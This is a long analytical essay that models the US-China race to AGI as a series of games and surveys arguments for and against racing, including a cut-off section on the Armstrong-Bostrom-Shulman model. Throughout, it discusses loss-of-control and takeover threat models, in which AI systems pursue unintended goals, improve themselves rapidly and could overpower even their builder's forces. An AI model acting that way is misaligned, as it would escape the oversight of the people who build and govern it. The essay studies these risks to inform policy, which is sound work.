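# The Race to AGI as a Suicide Race: The Game-Theoretic Case for US-China Cooperation on AI Regulation

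## The suicide race claim and the game theory needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, calls this contest a suicide race, meaning that both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He fears loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. He disagrees with the many American politicians and executives who call the contest an arms race and say the United States must hurry because the first state to build AGI will dominate the other. If Tegmark is right, each government has a selfish reason to restrain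 its own developers, and the two governments then have reason to agree on common rules.

Part of the dispute is about facts nobody has established yet, such as how likely loss of control is. The rest is about what two governments would logically do, given what each believes about the danger and about the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, covers this second part. Four small games are enough to state the disagreement precisely.

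### The entente strategy and Tegmark's reply

Tegmark was arguing against the "entente strategy", which Dario Amodei had just proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, and he worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and the entente strategy was his "current guess" at how to get it. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would turn the resulting lead, even a temporary one, into military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until the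 remaining adversaries found it better to take the same deal than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended. He credited the name "entente strategy" to a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American think tank, which he said laid out roughly the same plan.

Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI, and argued that the plan would damage the very thing it was supposed to protect, US national security. He did not number his premises, but there are four:

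1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
2. An AGI that nobody controls harms its builder as much as its builder's rival.
3. A race makes both sides cut corners on safety.
4. Tool AI, his term for AI that people can control and that serves specific goals, gives most of the benefits without the risk.

The argument depends most on its claim about timing, which concerns the order of events rather than the date AGI arrives. Tegmark observed that forecasts had shortened. Around 2019 the median AI researcher put AGI decades away, but by October 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a weak form of it in 2027. He saw no matching progress on safety. He wrote that much of what companies call alignment trains language models not to say bad things, when the real task is to give a system goals that suit humanity and make sure it keeps them as it improves itself. He also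 expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, combining language models with long-term memory, databases, code compilers and other tools, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids barely existed.

Tegmark then challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner could control its AGI, so it would have reason to share the plan. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a plan for controlling a system may reveal how the system works, which companies have commercial reasons to hide. The premise therefore remains one researcher's judgement about two unknown dates, though an informed one, since his group has worked on AI safety since 2017.

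Tegmark expected his opponents to dispute little about the harm that uncontrolled AGI would do. Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, both accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over. Tegmark wrote that they differ from him only in predicting that their own side will keep control. He compared AGI to a new and cleverer species, not to a technology like the steam engine, and nobody expects such a species to spare the government of the country where it first appeared.

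The claim about cutting corners is that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that a race on both sides virtually guarantees haste. Tegmark asserted both points more than he argued for them. He had made a similar point about companies the year before. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) listed "Don't start an arms race" among the precautions that the industry had already ignored, arguing that a race pushes everyone to put speed before safety. He added that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for well-meaning executives to slow down, and concluded, "No player can pause alone." That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a literal suicide race, as the games below show.

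Tegmark's examples of tool AI include the work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for its medical promise, self-driving cars, customised education and today's military AI, which commanders don't want to lose control of. Tool AI is controllable by his definition, but that leaves open how much of AGI's value it can deliver and whether a regulator can tell a controllable system from one that only seems controllable. Someone careless might also use a controllable system to help build an uncontrollable one. Tegmark thinks AGI adds little for now beyond what tool AI will bring, and he would wait another couple of decades for a safe version.

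### National standards first, agreement second

Tegmark proposes that governments start with domestic AI regulation instead of racing. The United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for drugs, aircraft and food for their own benefit. He wants governments to treat AI the same way, with few or no rules for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous tools. Companies could sell anything that met the standards. AGI would not meet them at present, so its developers would have to wait, as drug companies wait for approval, and would have a strong commercial motive to solve the control problem.

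Tegmark proposes a quantitative approval test like those for jet engines, whose risk of failure must stay below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must stay below 0.0001% per year. For AGI that might prove uncontrollable, he would regulate development as well as deployment, as governments already do for biological work that could start a pandemic.

Tegmark expects the two states to reach agreement afterwards without much trouble. Once countries had national standards for drugs and aircraft, their regulators found it useful to exchange information with foreign colleagues and align their rules, which helped exporters win approval abroad. Washington and Beijing would have the same motive to harmonise their AI standards. They would also want to press every other country to follow, so that no company could avoid the rules by moving somewhere with a weak or corrupt government.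 Tegmark calls the result a detente and claims it would make each side richer by a much greater factor than raising its share of the world's power to 100% would.

In this sequence, each state moves first because it gains by doing so whatever the other does. The comparison with drugs is weakest on this point, because a country that bans an unsafe drug does not fear that a neighbour will use that drug to conquer it. Whether AI differs depends on what happens to a state that holds back while its rival continues, and people who agree about almost everything else in the essay can still disagree about that.

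### The Manhattan Project proposal

The month after Tegmark's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed the kind of race he had warned against. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. All twelve members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which went to Congress on 19 November with 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which would make them a top national priority.

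The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is closer to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive work) than to the human-level AI in Tegmark's definition. Such a system is also harder to control, but the commission attached no conditions about control to the funding.

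The next day, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposal a suicide race and a threat to national security. He argued that a system better than humans at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. He also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. That charge goes further than the wording of the recommendation warrants, since the commissioners didn't address control there, though from Tegmark's point of view that omission is hardly better.

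Neither the commission nor Anthropic changed course. In February 2025, when Congress and the Trump administration had little interest in regulating AI, commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken were still promoting the idea in an Axios interview, *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). In a later post built around two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued for preserving America's lead in computing power, with tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories extract the innovations of American models.

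### Four games on one table

Tegmark distinguishes the two kinds of race by comparing the winner with the loser. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, and in a suicide race both lose massively. To decide what to do, a government instead needs to compare what it gets by racing with what it gets by holding back, for each thing its rival might do.

Two states, A and B, must each choose without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, in that player's own judgment. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

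| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

In the traditional notation, R is the reward for mutual restraint, T is the temptation to race against a rival who holds back, S is the "sucker's payoff" for holding back against a rival who races, and P is the punishment when both race. A strategy is dominant if it gives its player a better payoff than the alternative whatever the other side does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may be bad for both.

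Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, supplied numbers for this table and used the phrase "suicide race" nearly two years before Tegmark's essay. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) began with an ordinary arms race. Each side owns ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns. So T is 9 (ten gained, one spent), R is 0, P is −1 and S is −10. A does better by racing whether B holds back (9 rather than 0) or races (−1 rather than −10). The same is true for B, so racing is dominant for both and they end at −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which T > R > P > S.

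Suppose one rule changes, so that any building at all destroys everything. A builder loses its ten units and the one it spent, and a state that held back loses ten. T and P become −11, S stays at −10 and R stays at 0. Restraint is now better whether the rival holds back (0 rather than −11) or races (−10 rather than −11). Game theorists call a game with R > T and S > P a harmony game. No treaty is necessary, because each state would hold back even if it were sure that the other would race.

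In Grace's third case, halfway between the first two, building has an even chance of destroying everyone, and otherwise the old arms race rules apply. Each payoff is therefore the average of the two earlier ones, so T is −1, P is −6, R is 0 and S is −10. A does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. This is the trust dilemma, better known as the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together while either can catch a rabbit alone. Its conditions are R > T, P > S and R > P. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. Neither wants to exploit the other, but each may still race purely because it expects the other to.

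The same weapon can create different games at different stages. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and using them as a trust dilemma. If both sides can retaliate after an attack, the post gives the attacker a payoff of −2 for striking first, compared with 0 for peace, so neither side wants to start. But a strike also weakens the enemy's arsenal, so a state that is sure the enemy will fire does better by firing too (−4) than by waiting (−5).

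Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Its payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Each side wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races, because the worst result comes when both race. Grace did not discuss Chicken, but her rules produce it with one more change, which is that a lone builder works carefully, keeps control of the machine and takes the rival's wealth, while two hurried builders destroy everything. This takes Tegmark's claim about cutting corners to its extreme and adds the assumption that an unhurried builder succeeds. T is then 9, R is 0, S is −10 and P is −11. In each of the two equilibria, one state races and the other holds back. Each state therefore has reason to commit early and publicly to racing, so that the other has to hold back.

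| Game | What happens when someone builds | T | R | P | S | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A lone builder takes the rival's wealth | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | Even chance of that or of destruction for all | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Harmony game | Certain destruction for all | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Both hold back |
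| Chicken | A lone builder wins safely; two builders destroy all | 9 | 0 | −11 | −10 | One races, the other holds back |

The probability of destruction, p, determines which of the first three games the players are in. If the rival holds back, racing has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p and restraint has a payoff of 0, so racing is better only when p is below 45%. If the rival races, the payoffs are −1 − 10p for racing and −10 for restraint, so racing in self-defence is better only when p is below 90%. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, a trust dilemma from 45% to 90%, and a harmony game above 90%. These thresholds should not be applied to the real world. Grace warns that her parameters are made up, and that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. But in the real world too, two people can accept the same story about AI, disagree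 only about p, and correctly recommend opposite policies.

### Why anyone would run a suicide race

Tegmark's premises determine most of the payoffs in the table. If the first AGI escapes control and harms everyone alike, T, S and P are all about equally terrible. If tool AI delivers most of the benefits, R is well above zero. A prisoner's dilemma requires T to be greater than R, but here T is far lower because the winner of the race is harmed along with everyone else. Taken literally, then, the suicide race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

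Suppose the loss is exactly the same for everyone however many states race, and racing has no downside of its own. A state whose rival is certain to finish then gets the same result whether or not it races. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggested calling this game "Doomsday", and the post's author replied that restraint is only weakly dominant in it, meaning never worse than racing and sometimes better. Mutual racing is then also an equilibrium, since neither state gains by stopping alone, and fatalism could keep such a race going. But the tie disappears if a second racer makes disaster likelier or brings it sooner, as the claim that races make developers cut corners implies. A state then does better by staying out even when its rival races, so the game is still harmony.

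In a harmony game, any player gains by pausing alone. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people all over the world avoid without a treaty because almost nobody has an interest in doing it and almost everybody knows that. Yet a US congressional commission has voted unanimously for a report recommending an AGI race, and a leading AI company argues for keeping ahead of China.

The first explanation is that the racers misread their payoffs. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) points out that racing isn't necessarily in the racers' interest just because everyone is doing it, though people often infer that it is. In Grace's example, several cities each try to drag a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull is no reason for a city to want the biggest horse. If this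 explanation is right, the racers need better information, and Tegmark's sequence makes sense, because a government that understood the danger would restrain its own companies at once and would need its rival's help mainly to deal with third countries.

The other explanation is that the payoffs differ from Tegmark's. If there is a fair chance that the winner keeps control of its AI, T rises. If the winner then dominates the loser, S can be terrible even though the machines stay under control. Amodei fears this outcome and calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". The people who decide may also value outcomes differently from the countries they act for. Another reader of the 2026 post remarked that for an individual leader, fast progress to superintelligence might mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. *The Hopium Wars* describes a small group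 of researchers and investors who expect machines to replace humanity and welcome the prospect, so they don't see the race as suicidal.

If the payoffs do differ, it matters which game they create, and commentators disagree about that. In a trust dilemma, each state will hold back once it has good evidence that the other is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence is useless or even harmful, because a state would race even if it knew its rival had stopped. Only penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs would restrain it.

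## Arguments over the payoffs: prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who want their country to race seldom draw up a payoff table, but their position implies a prisoner's dilemma. Their main critics accept much of their account but dispute the payoffs, above all the claim that racing against a restrained rival (T) is better than mutual restraint (R). If the critics are right, and racing is still the best response to a rival that races, the two states are in a trust dilemma and an agreement could hold.

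### The case for racing

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He argued that by the time both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also understand that economic and military predominance is at stake, and that a state a few months behind might never catch up. Either could then break out of an agreement by starting an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. Aschenbrenner thought any arms control would be extremely unstable in those conditions. He asked how well the climate treaties had gone, and considered climate a dramatically easier problem.

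Hunter Ash, another advocate of racing quoted in the post, argues that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to fire back keeps its enemy from firing first. With AGI, according to those who fear it most, building the weapon is the same act as firing it. So if one state secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, a rival that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

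Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case before attacking it. They find four assumptions behind it:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing already or probably will.

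The third assumption usually rests on the fear that an authoritarian government would use its lead to abolish free elections and permanently entrench its control over people everywhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which the two authors quote, called Chinese dominance in AI the technology's greatest risk.

Someone who grants that AGI is dangerous can still defend racing. Delay would postpone the cures and faster growth that AGI might bring. Safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and may come to need them as assistants, so a slowdown would hold up their work. An intelligence explosion would also make even a short lead valuable.

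The fourth assumption is empirical. In *Our AI Race with China*, a page from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, Klon Kitchen says that China, Russia and North Korea "aren't waiting" for Mythos, an Anthropic model that found many security holes in software, but are taking what they can from other models and running their own programmes in parallel. That is good evidence that rivals won't stop using AI for cyberattacks, but it isn't evidence about whether China would race to AGI if the United States held back. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing. AGI is not yet the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

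The argument spread despite these doubts. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would seize lasting dominance. These ideas led to a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from getting there first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing with four payoffs. A state that races alone gets 4, because it wins the advantage. If both states hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Racing is therefore better for a state whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

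### Three revisions to the numbers

Their first revision lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because the winner bears catastrophic risks along with the loser. By "catastrophic" they mean an event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. An AI system with the wrong goals might take over. A group in control of an obedient AGI might use it to rule the world. A state that expects to lose might start a war to prevent it. Disruptions caused by AI might accumulate until society breaks down, or people might gradually hand power to AI systems because competition rewards those who do. Technical work on alignment removes only the first of these dangers. The others require laws, agreements and institutions, which take more time to develop than a race allows.

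Racing also weakens technical safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them, so they reach each new level knowing less than they otherwise would. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value, since a developer who can't risk stopping gains little from learning that a system is unsafe. Even if safety research needs progress at the frontier, as some claim, it may still suffer if that progress comes too fast.

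The two authors think nuclear war deserves more attention than it gets in this debate. AI-based intelligence could make it easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines, and a state that merely believes its own can be found has reason to put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Fast autonomous weapons could threaten command systems. AI advice could also shorten the time leaders have to decide, though the authors concede that well-trained systems might make better decisions than people do.

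The second revision lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the advantage may be smaller than racers assume. A state at capability level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Racers tend to expect that, at some level, a one-level lead will be enough to defeat everyone behind. Large leads may also be hard to keep, because followers can copy a leader's models through ordinary commercial access or steal them. The authors rate AI companies' security in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that expects to lose can also sabotage or bomb data centres.

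CNAS adds that a state with AGI must still apply it to gain wealth, power and influence. The system has to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which may sometimes be unworkable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability must be sudden, because rivals can match or interrupt a gradual one, and the AI must be able to defeat an enemy's nuclear retaliation.

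An AI system that invents more efficient algorithms might help its owner build a system that is even better at inventing them, and the owner's lead could then grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that possibility but point out that the same rapid improvement makes loss of control more likely. If nobody controls the system, no state holds the advantage. They conclude only that racers should modestly lower their expectations.

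The third revision raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. States that cooperate can develop safety techniques together, agree on tests and prepare their societies for advanced AI. Cooperation, unlike racing, may also make war less likely.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
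| A mutual race risks catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The advantage may be smaller | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

Most of the paper is about catastrophic risks, but these risks alone do not turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Even after the second revision of the payoffs, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better when the rival races. The trust dilemma therefore depends on the bonus for cooperation, and an advocate of racing will reply that this bonus assumes the cooperation that is in doubt.

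The authors could have avoided that objection. They count the catastrophic risks only when both states race, but a state that races alone is also hurrying, by their own definition of racing, and can also lose control. If that risk also lowers T by one point, to 2, while R stays at 3, the game becomes a trust dilemma without any bonus.

They also leave S at 0 after casting doubt on the advantage, even though they observe that losing the race is much less frightening if AI doesn't let the winner dominate. A higher S would strengthen the case for restraint, so the paper's premises support its conclusion better than its tables do. S can't rise very far, because a lone racer that loses control may destroy the restrained state too. But if S rose above 1 while T stayed below R, restraint would be the better choice even against a racing rival, and the game would be harmony.

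The tables also leave out the claim that a state's own racing makes its rival race. Real governments, unlike the players in these tables, can watch each other. A state that races persuades its rival that restraint is hopeless and that racing is the only protection, so believing that a race is inevitable can bring one about. The authors therefore don't believe that any rival is certain to race no matter what, and they decline to say whether a state should race against one. This is a good argument against a government that treats the race as inevitable, but a much weaker one against a government that has good evidence of a secret Chinese project.

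### The Manhattan Trap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the race is a trust dilemma partly because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford University, argue that such an advantage would make a race self-defeating. They grant that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these premises they derive three dangers, each of which a state would have to overcome to win.

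The first danger is war between great powers. If ASI can disarm a nuclear state, then a nuclear state whose rival is close to building it faces a threat to its existence, and may prefer a limited attack on the rival's data centres and chip factories to waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways this might be avoided. The threatened state might not understand what ASI means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no reason to race either. The ASI project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it needs so much power, construction and equipment. Or the threatened state might think it has a good chance of winning the race, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

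The leader faces a similar problem with espionage. A rival that can steal the leader's work keeps up easily, while one that can't has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. The authors don't estimate its probability, but argue that it is both worse and more likely if AGI gives a decisive advantage. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Its capabilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to open such a lead over every other AI system, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

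The third danger is that the few people in charge of an ASI that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States, which would make a coup much easier. A project built quickly and in secret would escape democratic oversight just when oversight mattered most. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to race on behalf of liberal democracy, but it is weaker as a claim about what governments will do, because the officials who expect to be in charge may not count the concentration of power as a loss.

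The argument works best against people who are certain that AGI will bring a decisive advantage and unworried about the other risks. Most of it doesn't apply to an advocate who expects a large but gradual gain, since rivals then have less reason to attack and researchers have more time. But that advocate must also give up the claim that a few months' delay could be fatal. Sarah Kreps goes further in her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND. The title of her contribution proposes that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability. If so, P is higher than either pair of critics thinks.

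### Root's sequence of games

The threat of attack need not lead to restraint, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies grow fastest if the two states cooperate, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds, one at a time, "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

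The result for repeated play is unexpected. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that patient players can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with no known end, because each can punish the other later. In Root's model, the possibility of striking first also makes competition fiercer. Katzke and Futerman expect the opposite, because they count a rival's likely attack as a drawback of racing, which lowers T.

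Root finds possible conditions for cooperation in support of non-proliferation only in his last extension, which adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the spread of AGI to more actors. He therefore agrees with the other critics that fear of the rival alone leads to more competition, while a danger common to both states can make restraint attractive.

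### Foreign domination and loss of control

A common danger may not be enough to stop a government from building ASI if it is equally afraid of its rival. Katzke and Futerman give a difficult example themselves. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because the chance of disaster is 10% if it builds and 20% if it waits.

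A state that fears domination as much as loss of control can still face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose either disaster is worth −100 and survival is worth 0, whether the state wins the race or both sides hold back. If the United States is certain to finish first, building is worth −10 whatever China does. Holding back is worth 0 if China also holds back and −100 if China builds. The United States therefore prefers to hold back when it trusts China and to build when it doesn't. In the example, it builds because a 20% chance of a Chinese project makes holding back worth −20. If inspections brought that chance below 10%, it would hold back, even with the same fears.

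The worse Washington considers Chinese domination, the more it needs to trust China not to build. If China would keep control of its system and Washington rated Chinese domination at only −50, Washington could tolerate up to a 20% chance that China builds. At −100 it can tolerate only 10%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes in a footnote that losing, however terrible, never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma by itself. Ash's argument about retaliation is therefore a strong reason to demand good inspections, but not a reason to reject an agreement that has them.

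A gain from winning changes the game. If the United States gains 20 from controlling the only ASI in the world, building is worth 8 (nine-tenths of 20, less 10), and Washington would build even if it were certain that China had stopped. The formal models address how large the prize must be for a given risk. Someone who wants ASI only so that China won't have it first sees no such prize and should accept a reliable agreement, but someone who wants the "eternal 1991" of Amodei's essay may not.

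Katzke and Futerman assume that states care only about survival, which leaves out the prize for winning. They then claim that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer that neither builds. The claim follows from their assumption but isn't true of every government. Even a state that wants only security might put some value on winning, because mutual restraint leaves it exposed to cheating for as long as the agreement lasts.

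A state that expects to win may value the prize so much that it would rather both sides race than both hold back. Game theorists call this deadlock, and the same forum post notes that the favourite can be in deadlock while its rival is not. Deadlock is worse for diplomacy than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to stop together. A state prefers the race only if it thinks the risk of losing control of AI is low enough, so the hardest government to bring to an agreement is one that expects to win and takes that risk lightly.

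The opposite error is possible too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. In that case P can fall below S, and a state might do better by holding back even if its rival races. If T is also below R, the game is harmony, as Tegmark's premises imply. If T is still above R, it is Chicken.

### Changes that make restraint likelier

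Katzke and Futerman cite political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) for the trust dilemma. Jervis studied how states that want only to be safe can end up in arms races. As Abraham and colleagues summarise the idea, a state that arms to protect itself often threatens others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. This problem is severe for AI, because a model that defends one country's networks may also be able to attack another's.

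Anything that raises the two payoffs of restraint, R and S, makes cooperation likelier, and so does anything that lowers the two payoffs of racing, T and P. Evidence that the rival will hold back also helps. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth qR + (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P, so in a trust dilemma a state should hold back when

q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

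The last of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables gives a threshold of 1/3, though they intend their numbers only as a ranking. Katzke and Futerman use 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, so restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 1/9 likely to show restraint too. Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make it a harmony game and contradict their text. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But if the payoff for restraint alone were −90, the threshold would rise from 11% to 92%, even with the payoff for mutual restraint unchanged. Whether imperfect inspections are enough therefore depends on how badly a state would fare if its rival cheated.

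Governments can raise R by keeping an agreement narrow, so that neither side has to give up the rest of AI. Beall (2025) took this approach in written testimony to Congress. He wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and was open to a deal with Beijing if both sides could verify it. A politician can take that position and still see the two countries as rivals.

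Penalties lower T. In the most drastic proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals sabotage any state that bids for sole dominance in AI. If the threat works, a lone racer can no longer expect to finish. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects the threat as not credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that leading projects will become hard to sabotage covertly, leaving missiles as the only deterrent. They add that better algorithms and distributed training could eventually make large data centres unnecessary for further progress, so the threat might only slow development temporarily.

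S rises when a state can survive coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. This strategy is attractive because Washington can begin without Beijing's consent, and because a state that fears cheating less needs less trust to keep an agreement.

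Resilience alone can also backfire. If better defences raise S from 0 to 2.5 in the racers' payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the game becomes Chicken: a state prefers restraint if its rival races, but still prefers to race if its rival holds back. The United States would have made itself safer but also given China a reason to race ahead, since China could expect Washington to respond with restraint.

Nobody should want to lower P by making a mutual race more dangerous, but governments can learn how dangerous it already is. The states may face a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which cooperation is stable. Abraham and colleagues find that this depends on whether both states believe that the shared risk outweighs the gain from being first. If only Washington comes to fear loss of control, Beijing still prefers to race against a restrained United States, and Washington's restraint would give it the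 opportunity.

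## One-shot models: how bad loss of control must be before pausing pays

In a one-shot model, each side decides once. The model includes three things that a ranking of payoffs leaves out: how much speed a state gains by taking less care, how much that speed improves its chance of winning, and how likely the haste is to end in disaster. With numbers for all three, one can calculate how bad loss of control must be before a government does better by pausing.

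### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the model that later researchers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on which team takes the fewest precautions.

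A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number from 0 to 1. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to turn certain defeat into certain victory. A team with enmity 0 would accept no risk, because it doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 would accept any risk, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

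Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

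The authors derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
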